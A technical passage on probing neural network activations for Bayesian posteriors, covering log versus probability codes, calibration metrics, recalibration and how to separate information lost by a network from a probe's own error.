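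This is good evidence that the concepts have distinct directions, but not that the code is logarithmic. "Actress" leaves no doubt about gender, so every posterior in the experiment is close to 0 or 1. Activations move between these extremes along a single direction under both a probability code and a log code. The two codes differ in how far the activations move for intermediate posteriors, which these word pairs don't provide.

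Their check of the theorem's conditions is also unconvincing. They rescaled the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to one and treated the result as a posterior. Even at the fifth percentile, the doubt ε was 0.747. They then multiplied |ln 0.747| = 0.291 by the measured total variation distances and got at most 0.086, which they consider negligible. But the logarithm is small because ε is close to 1, whereas the theorem requires ε to be close to 0. With ε = 0.01 and the largest measured distance, 0.294, the product would be 1.35.

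### From joint to marginal posteriors

The log code in this theorem covers the joint posterior over all the latents, with one entry for every combination of values. A researcher usually wants the marginal posterior of a single concept. In a probability code, this marginal is a sum of entries, but its logarithm is generally not a sum of entries in the log code.

Suppose there are two binary latents, A and B.

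| Context | P(A=1, B=1) | P(A=1, B=0) | P(A=0, B=1) | P(A=0, B=0) | P(A=1) | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.516 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.516 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding a constant to all the log posteriors doesn't change the softmax output, so only the log-ratios between combinations matter. The log-ratios to the last combination are 2.197, −2.197 and 0 for the first context, and −2.197, 2.197 and 0 for the second. For the third they are all 0, halfway between the other two, so any linear readout must give the third context the average of its outputs for the first two. If those outputs are correct, their average is 1.516, but the correct log-odds for the third context are 0.

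*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the context almost determines all the latents, so that their joint conditional entropy tends to 0. The latents are then nearly independent given the context, so the logarithm of the joint posterior is close to the sum of the marginal log posteriors. Substituting this sum into the earlier theorem makes the activations approximately linear in the concepts' marginal log posteriors. The substitution fails in the first two contexts of the table above, where A and B are strongly dependent.

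The argument about logistic probes builds on this result. A probe with the lowest possible log loss outputs the posterior, so its scores before the softmax equal the marginal log posteriors plus a shared constant. If the activations contain these log posteriors multiplied by a block of columns A₁, the probe can recover them with a weight matrix W that satisfies W A₁ ≈ I, where I is the identity matrix. W must also cancel the contributions of the other concepts, which is possible only if their columns don't overlap too much with A₁. Under these conditions, an ordinary logistic probe trained on labels estimates the concept's posterior without receiving a posterior as a target.

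To support the assumption of low entropy, *Concept Component Analysis* reports the entropy of the probes' predictions on the same 27 concepts. It was mostly below 0.15 bits for Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. But an overconfident probe would also give low values, and low entropy for one concept in an isolated word doesn't imply low joint entropy for all the latents of a text. When labelled words are perfectly separable, the weights of a logistic probe grow without limit unless a penalty limits them, so the size of its scores depends on the penalty as well as on the network.

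The paper also describes a simulation with five binary latents and ten-dimensional activations, which have room for the ten marginal probabilities but not for all 32 joint ones. A logistic probe reached 92.3% accuracy, so ten dimensions were enough to classify the latents well. But for a binary latent, a probability and its log-odds cross the decision threshold at the same point, so we again can't tell from accuracy which of the two the activations encode.

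The paper's main practical contribution is a method that decomposes activations into concepts without labels. The features it finds had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the outputs of logistic probes, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for features from sparse autoencoders. The logistic probes served as the reference, so this comparison assumes that they recover the log posterior.

### A test that separates the codes

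A direct test needs contexts with known posteriors, including many confident ones. The researcher fits two linear probes to the same activations from the same training contexts, one to predict the probability and the other to predict the log-odds, and selects each probe's penalty from the same range. The researcher then converts the predicted log-odds into probabilities so that both probes' errors are on the same scale. Comparing each probe's R² on its own target would be misleading, because a few very confident contexts can account for most of the variance of the log-odds.

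The next step is to split the held-out contexts by their exact posterior, for example into those between 0.2 and 0.8 and those outside that range. Either code would produce a tie in the moderate group, so a tie there doesn't help distinguish them, but a clear difference in the confident group favours one of them.

A difference can also appear in the moderate group, because a single line has to fit all the contexts. In the evidence-count example, now with eleven tokens, the best line for the probability gives 0.577 where the posterior is 0.7, 0.731 where it is 0.927, and 1.35 where it is practically 1. Most eleven-token strings give a posterior fairly close to 0 or 1, and fitting them tilts the line away from the moderate contexts. If the difference nearly vanishes when both probes are refitted on moderate contexts alone, the curve of the logarithm caused it. If a large error remains, the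 activations are probably linear in neither the probability nor its logarithm.

A switching source is also better for this test than one with a fixed type, because with a fixed type a plain copy of the input would be mistaken for a log code. The comparison should cover every layer, since a network might add up evidence in one layer and convert it to probabilities in the next.

### Activations that hold the posterior and defeat the probe

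Activations can contain the exact posterior in a form that no linear probe can read on either scale. Suppose one entry holds the log-odds of the type, with the sign flipped in a random half of the contexts, and a second entry is −1 where the sign was flipped and +1 elsewhere. Multiplying the two entries recovers the log-odds exactly, but a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them. Its R² is 0 because the flips are unrelated to the type.

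A more realistic obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more latents than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose a network stores three latents with log-odds L₁, L₂ and L₃ in only two activation entries, L₁ + L₃ and L₂ + L₃. If the context provides evidence about at most one latent at a time, a nonlinear decoder can recover all three, because evidence about the first changes only the first entry, evidence about the second changes only the second, and evidence about the third changes both equally. A linear probe for L₁ can't separate it from L₃. If the three log-odds have equal variance and zero mean, the best such probe reaches an R² of only 2/3, even though the activations are linear in the log-odds.

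Curvature has a similar effect, as with the bent curves that Sarfati and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B.

### Random features that pass the probe

Conversely, a linear probe can read a posterior from a network that has learned nothing. Three binary tokens, for example, form only eight strings. Seven random cosine functions of the tokens, together with the probe's constant, will almost certainly give eight linearly independent vectors, so a linear probe can fit any function of the string exactly. It would recover the probability, the log-odds and any labelling of the strings with an R² of 1, so we could not use its scores to determine whether the network encodes the probability or the log-odds.

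*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) extends this to continuous inputs. Building on the theory of random features, it states that a linear probe can read a latent from a sufficiently wide random map if the latent is smooth enough for the kernel, the measure of similarity that the map approximates. In the paper's simulation, two latents passed through 256 fixed random cosines and then a small network. Even without training, a network with about 100 hidden units let a linear probe recover the latents almost perfectly.

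A reverse regression, which measures how much of the activations' variance the latents explain, distinguishes the trained from the untrained networks. With 1,024 hidden units, the reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network. Training the network to report the latents raised it to 0.78, or to 0.99 when a penalty on large weights discouraged low-variance encodings. The forward R² was 1.000 with and without the penalty.

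Real networks fell between these extremes. In DINOv3, a pretrained image model, a probe recovered the positions of objects in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88. An untrained copy reached 0.33 with the same penalty on the probe's weights and 0.66 with a tuned penalty. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested the probes on scenes with the same layout in another visual style. The average correlation between prediction and truth, measured on a different summary of the activations, fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Pretraining had added something that random features lack, even though the positions explained only a modest share of the activity.

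These experiments used image models and probed for the latents themselves rather than posteriors. But the untrained copy is an equally useful control for posteriors, especially if there are far more contexts than activation dimensions and the probe is tested on contexts it wasn't fitted on. If a log-odds probe beats a probability probe by the same margin on the trained and untrained networks, the difference probably comes from the input and the architecture rather than from training.

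When a network is wide enough for a probe to read both the probability and the log-odds, the reverse regression, which predicts the activations from each in turn, can show which accounts for more of the variance. The posterior could still be present if both reverse scores were low. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that their measure gives little weight to information in low-variance directions, and a latent that improves predictions by a few hundredths of a nat may well occupy such a direction.

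## How should a probe be trained and scored when its target is a probability?

A probe for a posterior has to output the right probabilities, not just rank the texts in the right order. Most researchers know only the true value of the latent for each text, such as a 0 or a 1, but a few also know the exact posterior. Either is enough to train the probe, but accuracy, the usual score, can't show whether its probabilities are correct.

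### Training on true values

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a loss. It is proper if the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and strictly proper if any other stated probability gives a higher expected loss. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is squared error, called the Brier score when the prediction is a probability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, note that the misclassification rate is proper but not strictly so, because it depends only on which side of one half the stated probability lies.

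Strict propriety is the reason that true values suffice for training. Among all texts with activations h, let P(z|h) be the share for which the latent has the value z. If a probe outputs the distribution q for these texts, its expected log loss is

−Σ P(z|h) ln q(z) = −Σ P(z|h) ln P(z|h) + Σ P(z|h) ln( P(z|h) / q(z) ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the probe. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals P(z|h). This holds for every h, so the best unrestricted predictor is P(Z|H). For a latent with values 0 and 1, squared error leads to the same predictor, because it is lowest at the mean of Z given h, which is P(Z=1|h).

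In the two-type source, each occurrence of the string 110 is labeled 0 or 1, but outputting 0.7 for all of them gives the lowest average loss.

P(Z|H) equals the posterior P(Z|C) only if the activations keep all the information in the context about the latent. Otherwise P(Z|H) is the average of the posteriors of all contexts with the same activations, weighted by how often each context occurs. For example, if a network computed the same vector for 110 and 111, the best output for both would be 0.845, the weighted average of 0.7 and 0.927. A linear probe can also represent only some functions of the activations, so with unlimited data logistic regression finds the weights whose outputs have the smallest average divergence from P(Z|H).

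*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a probe of this kind on language models that grade other models' answers. The probe is a linear regression on the residual stream at the last token, trained with the Brier score to predict whether the grade is correct. Nobody knows the exact posterior in such a case, so training and scoring have to rely on the labels alone.

### Training on the posterior

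If the exact posterior is known, the probe can learn from it directly by minimising the average of

Σ P(z|C) ln( P(z|C) / q(z) ).

The expected log loss on true values equals the expected KL divergence of the probe's prediction from the posterior, plus the conditional entropy H(Z|C), which no probe can change. Training on true values and training on the posterior therefore have the same best probe, and would give the same result with unlimited data. With limited data, training on the posterior gives a less noisy fit, because each true value is the posterior p plus random noise with variance p(1 − p).

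Suppose a researcher estimates the posterior after 110 from 100 labelled examples of that string. The frequency of ones among the labels has a standard error of 0.046, so an estimate of 0.65 or 0.75 would not be unusual. If the label were the posterior itself, one example would be enough to give its value.

The noise matters more when the probe has many weights. A linear regression with d weights, fitted to N labelled examples, has an expected squared error of roughly dσ²/N around the best linear prediction, where σ² is the average variance of the noise. With 64 weights, 1,000 examples and the two-type source's σ² of 0.157, this error is about 0.010, or about 11% of the variance of the posterior (0.093). If the posterior is an exact linear function of the activations, regression on the posterior recovers it from as few as 65 examples.

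Repeated sampling gives a target between a single outcome and the exact probability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict whether a language model answers a question correctly. The target is either a single outcome or the share of correct answers over 50 samples. Averaging over 50 samples cuts the noise variance by a factor of 50.

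Labels drawn at random with the right probabilities preserve the posterior on average, but rounding the posterior to 0 or 1 does not. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) compares probes trained on an uncertainty score with probes trained on the same score after a threshold at 0.5. For the two-type source, this threshold would turn posteriors of 0.7 and 0.927 both into 1. A probe that learned these targets perfectly would give type 1 a probability of 1 after 110 and be wrong three times in ten.

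Squared error on the posterior is also a valid loss. With ordinary linear regression, the predicted probabilities add up to 1, but some can be negative or exceed 1. A softmax output trained with Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps them between 0 and 1. Which fits better depends partly on whether the activations are linear in the probabilities or in their logarithms.

If the posterior is computed from a wrong description of the source, the probe will learn the wrong probabilities. So it is worth scoring the trained probe on the latent variable's true values too, even if training did not use them. If the probe's outputs match the computed posterior but not the observed frequencies, the calculation is probably wrong.

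### Why log-odds make a difficult target

A researcher who expects the activations to be linear in the log-odds may want to use the log-odds as the regression target. Squared error then puts most of the weight on contexts whose posterior is close to 0 or 1. With eleven tokens from the two-type source, 31% of strings have a posterior above 0.997 or below 0.003, and these strings account for 69% of the variance of the log-odds.

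An error of a given size in the log-odds matters much less when the posterior is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. At a posterior of 0.5, an error of 1 in the log-odds changes the probability to 0.731 or 0.269 and adds 0.120 nats of log loss. At 0.999, lowering the log-odds by 1 changes the probability only to 0.997 and adds 0.0007 nats. Squared error on the log-odds penalises both errors equally, so the fit may be less accurate at 0.5 in exchange for an improvement at 0.999 that hardly affects the probabilities.

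Clipping the posteriors to the range from 0.01 to 0.99 before taking log-odds reduces the problem. No target then exceeds 4.6 in absolute value, and the near-certain strings account for 51% of the variance instead of 69%. Clipping also removes the infinite log-odds of contexts that determine the latent variable. But clipping is nonlinear, so activations that were exactly linear in the log-odds are no longer linear in the clipped log-odds.

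Cross-entropy between the posterior and the probe's output is usually the better choice. It differs from the Kullback-Leibler divergence only by a constant, and a small error ΔL in the log-odds raises the loss by about ½ p(1 − p)(ΔL)², where p is the posterior probability. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. The probe is still linear in the log-odds, but the loss weights each error by how much it changes the probabilities.

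### The width of a continuous posterior

For a continuous latent such as a player's rating, a probe trained on Z with squared error estimates the posterior mean. A second probe, trained on Z², estimates E[Z²|H], and the two together give the variance:

Var(Z|H) = E[Z²|H] − (E[Z|H])².

For a latent with values 0 and 1, Z² equals Z, so the second probe adds no information and the variance is p(1 − p).

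The subtraction can magnify small errors. If the posterior has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 10, the second probe should output 250,100, of which only 100 is the variance. An error of 0.04% in that output is as large as the variance, so the variance estimate can easily come out negative. Subtracting the overall mean of Z before squaring helps, especially if the posterior means don't vary much between contexts.

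A linear probe can also fail here because the second moment is μ² + v, where μ is the posterior mean and v is the posterior variance. Even if one activation entry is exactly μ and another is exactly v, no weighted sum of the two gives μ² + v. It is safer to fit the mean first and then train a second probe on the squared errors (Z − μ)², whose average in each context is v. These errors should come from examples that the first probe was not fitted on, since its errors on training data are too small. Any error in the fitted mean adds its square to the estimated variance.

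Squared errors are noisy targets. For a Gaussian posterior, a variance estimated from N examples in the same context has a relative standard error of √(2/N), so reducing that error to 10% takes 200 examples. If the exact posterior is known, training the probe to predict its variance directly avoids this noise.

Kalburge and Lengyel instead divided each continuous posterior into 209 to 300 bins and trained softmax probes to reproduce it. They used the full distribution as the target, rather than its moments, because this forces the probe to capture the whole shape and output valid probabilities.

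They also provide a reference score from a "mean-oracle" that always has the correct mean but assumes a fixed width. A probe has to beat this score to show that it can read how the uncertainty changes. In one experiment, they trained networks to combine two cues of low reliability and then tested them on more reliable cues. By the end of training, these networks scored about the same as the mean-oracle.

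The variance must also depend on something other than position in the sequence. In a Kalman filter with known noise, the posterior variance depends only on how many measurements have arrived, so a probe could predict it perfectly from position. In Kalburge and Lengyel's task, hidden changes in the noise level made the correct variance depend on the measurements too.

### Checking the probabilities against frequencies

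When the exact posterior is unknown, the usual check is calibration. A reliability diagram groups the test examples by the probe's output and plots the observed frequency of Z=1 in each group against that output. If the probe is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal.

Checking a probe's outputs against observed frequencies requires grouping the examples by output, not by true value. On three-token strings from the two-type source, a perfect probe's output averages only 0.685 for type 1 and 0.315 for type 0. A plot of outputs against true values would therefore make the outputs look too close to 0.5, even though each one matches the observed frequency of type 1 among the strings that receive it.

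Most probes output a different number for almost every example, so researchers sort the outputs into bins, and the choice of bins can decide the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rainfall forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different diagrams. They instead use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. The method merges neighbouring groups where the raw frequencies would fall as the output rises, so the data determine the bins. They also add bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecast would deviate from it by chance.

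The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average absolute gap between each bin's mean output and its observed frequency, weighted by the bin's share of the examples. Because the gaps are absolute, random errors can't cancel between bins, so even a perfect probe has an ECE above 0 on a finite test set. On 200 three-token strings, with one bin for each of the four possible outputs, the exact posterior has an expected ECE of about 0.042.

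*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found by simulation that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that it is smaller when every bin holds the same number of examples than when every bin has the same width. Wide bins can also cause an error in the other direction, because outputs that are too high can cancel outputs that are too low in the same bin. With unlimited data, only this second error remains.

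One correction subtracts an estimate of the part of the error due to chance. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends this for hypothesis tests, since tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid bins by fitting a recalibration function on one part of the data and measuring how much it lowers the loss on the rest. The true calibration error is the largest reduction that any such function could achieve, so on average the estimate is too low rather than too high.

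### Calibrated and useless

A probe that ignores the activations and always outputs the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If half of the sources are type 1 and the probe outputs 0.5 every time, the observed frequency is 0.5 and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) prefers the Brier score because a probe near chance has a trivially low ECE.

Murphy's decomposition from 1973 shows what calibration leaves out. Group the examples by the probe's output, and let w be the share of examples in a group, q the output, f the observed frequency of Z=1, and b the base rate. Then

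Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w(f − b)² + Σ w(q − f)².

The first term, the uncertainty, is the score of a probe that always outputs the base rate. The second, the resolution, measures how much the frequency differs between groups. The third, the reliability, measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability. Subtracting the reliability from the resolution and dividing by the uncertainty gives the R² of the probe's output as a prediction of the label.

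*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the decomposition to every strictly proper scoring rule. For log loss, the squared differences become Kullback-Leibler divergences.

Four probes for the two-type source after three tokens show how the scores differ. The first outputs the exact posterior. The second is overconfident. It outputs 0.90 when the posterior is 0.70 and 0.99 when it is 0.927, and likewise 0.10 when it is 0.30 and 0.01 when it is 0.073. The third uses only which token is in the majority, and outputs 0.784 or 0.216. The fourth always outputs 0.5.

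| Probe | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0 | 0 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.482 |
| Overconfident | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.149 | 0.027 | 0.093 | 0.184 | 0.609 |
| Majority only | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.522 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

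The overconfident probe makes the same guesses as the exact posterior and ranks the strings in the same order, so its accuracy and AUROC are both at the ceiling. Its log loss is much higher because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the string is 110 and the source is type 0, the log loss is 1.20 nats for the exact posterior and 2.30 for the overconfident probe. Miscalibration raises the overconfident probe's average log loss by more than ignoring the difference between 110 and 111 raises the majority probe's.

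The majority probe shows that calibration doesn't imply a correct posterior. Among the strings for which it outputs 0.784, the source is type 1 exactly 78.4% of the time, but the correct probability is 0.7 for some of those strings and 0.927 for the rest. Only a comparison with the exact posterior or with a higher-resolution probe would reveal this error.

Rankings of real probes can also depend on the measure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares a linear probe with a small neural network on the same task, after recalibrating both. The neural network had the lower ECE (0.039 against 0.072), but the linear probe had the lower Brier score (0.184 against 0.196). Since the Brier score also depends on resolution, the linear probe probably separated the cases better, though it was less well calibrated.

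### Too many dimensions for the number of examples

We should expect logistic regression on thousands of activation entries to be overconfident. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features from a logistic model. Although the fitted model had the correct form, its coefficients were about 1.5 times too large on average. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.78 and 0.927 into 0.978. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, show that the inflation also occurs when the features are correlated, as activation entries generally are.

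The probe is overconfident because it fits chance patterns in the training labels. These patterns lengthen the weight vector, which pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, and also turn it away from the correct direction. Part of the probe's score on a new example is then noise, so the true probability is closer to one half than the score implies.

*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves that logistic regression is over-confident at every confidence level, even with far more examples than features. The proof assumes Gaussian features, labels that follow a logistic model, and no regularisation. For d features and N examples, the calibration error is roughly proportional to d/N. If there are more features than examples, a linear probe can usually separate the training labels perfectly. Its weights then grow without limit, and nearly all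 its outputs end up close to 0 or 1.

A penalty on large weights reduces the problem. Bai and colleagues note that it generally lowers the calibration error as long as it shrinks the weight vector without turning it much further from the correct direction. They also warn that the best penalty for accuracy may differ from the best one for calibration. The penalty for a probe meant to output probabilities should therefore be chosen by log loss on held-out data. Too strong a penalty makes the probe underconfident, and an extremely strong one makes it output nearly the base rate for every input.

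*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per domain, linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks in every domain. The paper takes this as a sign that the information is already largely linearly separable. But more flexible probes can overfit more easily, so with so few examples the neural networks might have done worse even if some of the information were nonlinear.

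### Recalibrating on held-out data

Temperature scaling divides the probe's log-odds by a single number T, chosen to minimise log loss. Platt scaling also adds a constant. Both need examples that were not used to fit the probe. An unregularised logistic regression already has the scale that minimises log loss on its training data, so fitting T on that data would give exactly 1, however overconfident the probe was on new text.

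For the overconfident probe in the table, the best temperature is about 2.13. It changes the outputs 0.90 and 0.99 to 0.737 and 0.897, and lowers the log loss from 0.609 to 0.486 nats. The loss doesn't quite reach 0.482 because temperature scaling divides both log-odds by the same number, which leaves their ratio at 2.1 when the correct ratio is 3. Given enough data, isotonic regression could restore 0.7 and 0.927, because the outputs are already in the right order. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that isotonic regression largely corrected a systematic bias in the outputs of linear probes on a language model. Isotonic regression is more flexible than temperature scaling, so it needs more held-out examples.

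Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove that Platt scaling can be the best possible recalibration of a linear classifier's scores, even when there are more features than training examples. Their proof assumes Gaussian features, a large held-out set, and a specific S-shaped curve, close to the logistic curve, relating score to probability. The further the fitted weights point from the correct direction, the more the recalibrated outputs shrink towards one half.

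Recalibration can't recover information that a badly aligned probe has missed. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the outputs, so the AUROC stays the same. Raising the AUROC takes more examples, a better penalty or less noisy targets.

### When the base rate changes

Researchers often train probes on balanced data and then apply them to text in which one value of the latent is rare. If only the base rate changes, from b to b′, the likelihood ratio stays the same, so every log-odds output should shift by

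ln( b′/(1 − b′) ) − ln( b/(1 − b) ).

If the latent has more than two values, the researcher adds each value's ln(b′/b) to its log-probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose that only 10% of the sources are type 1 instead of half. The shift is −2.197, so the correction changes an output of 0.7 to 0.206 and an output of 0.927 to 0.585. Without the correction, a probe that output the correct probabilities on balanced three-token strings would have a log loss of 0.482 nats on the new strings. This is worse than the 0.325 nats it would get by always outputting the new base rate. With the correction, its log loss falls to 0.241 nats. The AUROC is 0.837 throughout, because neither the base rate nor a constant shift affects it.

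If the new base rate is unknown, a small labelled sample from the new text is enough to estimate the shift. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) fits the same kind of shift, a single constant, to the margin between "yes" and "no" in language models' own answers, though it corrects a bias towards one answer rather than a new base rate. On held-out problems, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.8% to 94.2%.

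Adding a constant to the log-odds isn't enough if the relation between the latent and the activations has changed too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. The probe stayed calibrated on another set of factual questions but was less well calibrated on SimpleQA, where correct answers were rarest. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it still ranked the answers well, but its probabilities were wrong. Either a different base rate or log-odds that are too large or too small in magnitude for the new task would produce this pattern. Fitting Platt scaling to a few hundred labelled answers from the new task would help distinguish these explanations. If only the base rate had changed, the fitted slope would be close to 1 and the constant would make the whole correction.

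## How can missing information be told from a failure of the model?

On three-token strings from the two-type source, two different failures produce almost the same log loss. If a network's activations encode only the last token, the best probe on them has a loss of 0.611 nats. The overconfident probe, which distorts an exact posterior, has a loss of 0.609. No probe can get below 0.482, so most of the loss is unavoidable in both cases. The losses alone don't show that the first failure is in the network and the second is in the probe.

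### Splitting the log loss into three parts

Suppose that a probe turns the activations into a distribution q over the values of the latent. As in the argument for training on true values, its expected log loss for given activations is the entropy of P(Z|h) plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P(Z|h) and q. Averaging over the activations gives

E[−ln q(Z|H)] = H(Z|H) + E[KL(P(Z|H) ‖ q)].

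The entropy H(Z|H) mixes uncertainty that the context leaves open with uncertainty that the network creates by discarding information. The conditional mutual information isolates what the network discarded:

I(Z;C|H) = H(Z|H) − H(Z|C,H).

This is how much someone who already has the activations would still learn about the latent by reading the context. Because the network computes its activations from the context, someone who has the context learns nothing more from the activations, so H(Z|C,H) = H(Z|C). Substituting gives

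E[−ln q(Z|H)] = H(Z|C) + I(Z;C|H) + E[KL(P(Z|H) ‖ q)].

The right-hand side is the sum of the uncertainty about Z that remains given the context, the information about Z that the activations lost from the context, and the probe's error. None of these terms can be negative. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* for networks that recover clean text from corrupted text. They also show that the second term, I(Z;C|H), equals the average divergence between P(Z|C) and P(Z|H), so it is zero only if the activations preserve the posterior.

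| Case (three tokens) | Withheld by the context | Lost by the activations | Due to the probe | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.482 | 0 | 0 | 0.482 |
| Network that remembers only the last token | 0.482 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Overconfident probe on full activations | 0.482 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.609 |
| Last token only, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.482 | 0.129 | 0.154 | 0.765 |

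The third row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding. In the last row, the network has lost the information from two tokens, and the probe also outputs 0.9 where the remaining information supports only 0.7.

Earlier work on probing used a coarser split. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property and the activations, I(Z;H) = H(Z) − H(Z|H). *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) writes the probe's loss as H(Z) − I(Z;H) plus the probe's divergence, and points out that a low loss can come from informative activations or from a well-fitted probe. But H(Z) − I(Z;H) equals H(Z|H), which doesn't separate uncertainty left by the context from information lost by the network. The coarser split is enough when the context determines the property, because the context then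 leaves no uncertainty. For a partially identified latent, it would count information missing from the context as a failure of the network.

### The same split for squared error, but not for accuracy

Squared error splits in the same way. Santoso and colleagues show that for any prediction g,

E[(Z − g)²] = E[Var(Z|C)] + E[(E[Z|C] − E[Z|H])²] + E[(E[Z|H] − g)²].

In the proof, Z − g is the sum of three uncorrelated differences, Z − E[Z|C], E[Z|C] − E[Z|H] and E[Z|H] − g, so their average squares add up. For the last-token network the split is 0.157 + 0.053 + 0 = 0.210, and for the overconfident probe it is 0.157 + 0 + 0.027 = 0.184. Forgetting two tokens therefore gives a clearly higher squared error than overconfidence, but about the same log loss, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. With both faults, the squared error is 0.25, no better than always answering 0.5.

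For a latent with values 0 and 1, the middle term is zero only if the activations preserve the posterior. For other numerical latents, the term is zero whenever the activations preserve the posterior mean, even if they lose information about the posterior's spread.

Accuracy has no comparable split. A researcher could still compare the ceiling with the best accuracy achievable from the activations, but the two can be equal even when the activations don't preserve the posterior. A network that stores only the majority raises the log loss by 0.040 nats, and the overconfident probe raises it by 0.128 nats, but neither lowers accuracy. Changing a stated probability affects accuracy only if it changes the best guess. The shortfall in accuracy therefore doesn't measure the distance between two distributions, unlike the terms of the log-loss split.

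### Lost by the activations or missed by the probe

With the exact posterior, a researcher can calculate H(Z|C) and subtract it from the probe's held-out loss. What remains is the sum of the activations' loss and the probe's own error. Separating these two is harder because nobody knows P(Z|H). But neither can be negative, so

I(Z;C|H) ≤ probe's log loss − H(Z|C).

If a probe's error is close to the limit, this proves that the activations lost little of the context's information about the latent variable. An error far above the limit doesn't show whether the activations lost information, because the probe itself may be at fault.

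One way to find out is to try better probes on the same activations. Santoso and colleagues divide the probe's error further, into the error of the best possible probe of the chosen kind and the extra error of the fitted probe. More training examples or a better penalty can reduce only the extra error. If a nonlinear probe has a lower held-out loss than the best linear probe, the linear form accounts for at least the difference.

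A badly chosen penalty can make a probe score low even when the activations fully preserve the information. In an example from Santoso and colleagues, the activations have two independent entries, and the target is a rescaled copy of one of them, with variance 1. With unlimited data and a ridge penalty of 1, the probe's R² is 0.69 if that entry has variance 0.8, but 0.31 if it has variance 0.2. An entry with a small variance needs a large weight, which the penalty discourages. As the penalty approaches zero, R² approaches 1 in both cases.

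A probe's linear form can lower its score even when the context determines the variable. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that ridge probes recovered a running count and the position in the sequence from the pretrained models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with an R² of 0.9998. For the empirical frequency, the R² was only 0.904 for Qwen and 0.779 for Llama. The text fully determines this frequency, but it is the count divided by the position, and a linear probe computes a weighted sum, which cannot divide one entry by another. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the probe rather than from information missing in the activations.

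The information may also be at another position or layer. Suppose a network receives two independent random bits and stores each one at the other's position. A probe for each bit at its own position does no better than chance, but a probe on both positions together recovers both bits. "Lost by the activations" therefore means lost by the particular activations the probe receives.

### Scoring against the posterior as well as the label

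The simplest check is to compare the probe's outputs with the posterior mean as well as with the true value. For a given set of outputs, the squared error against the label is the average posterior variance plus the squared error against the posterior mean. Dividing by the variance of Z and rearranging gives

R² against the label = ceiling × R² against the posterior mean.

If a probe scores low against the label but high against the posterior mean, the context limits it. After three tokens, the ceiling on R² against the label is 0.371. An exact posterior reaches that ceiling and scores 1 against the posterior mean. The last-token network scores 0.160 against the label and 0.432 against the posterior mean, and the overconfident probe scores 0.264 and 0.712. In all three cases, the score against the label is the ceiling times the score against the posterior mean.

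A high R² against the posterior still needs a control with shuffled belief states, like the one Shai and colleagues ran on small transformers. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) refits the probe on the shuffled examples with the same settings and tests it on unshuffled ones.

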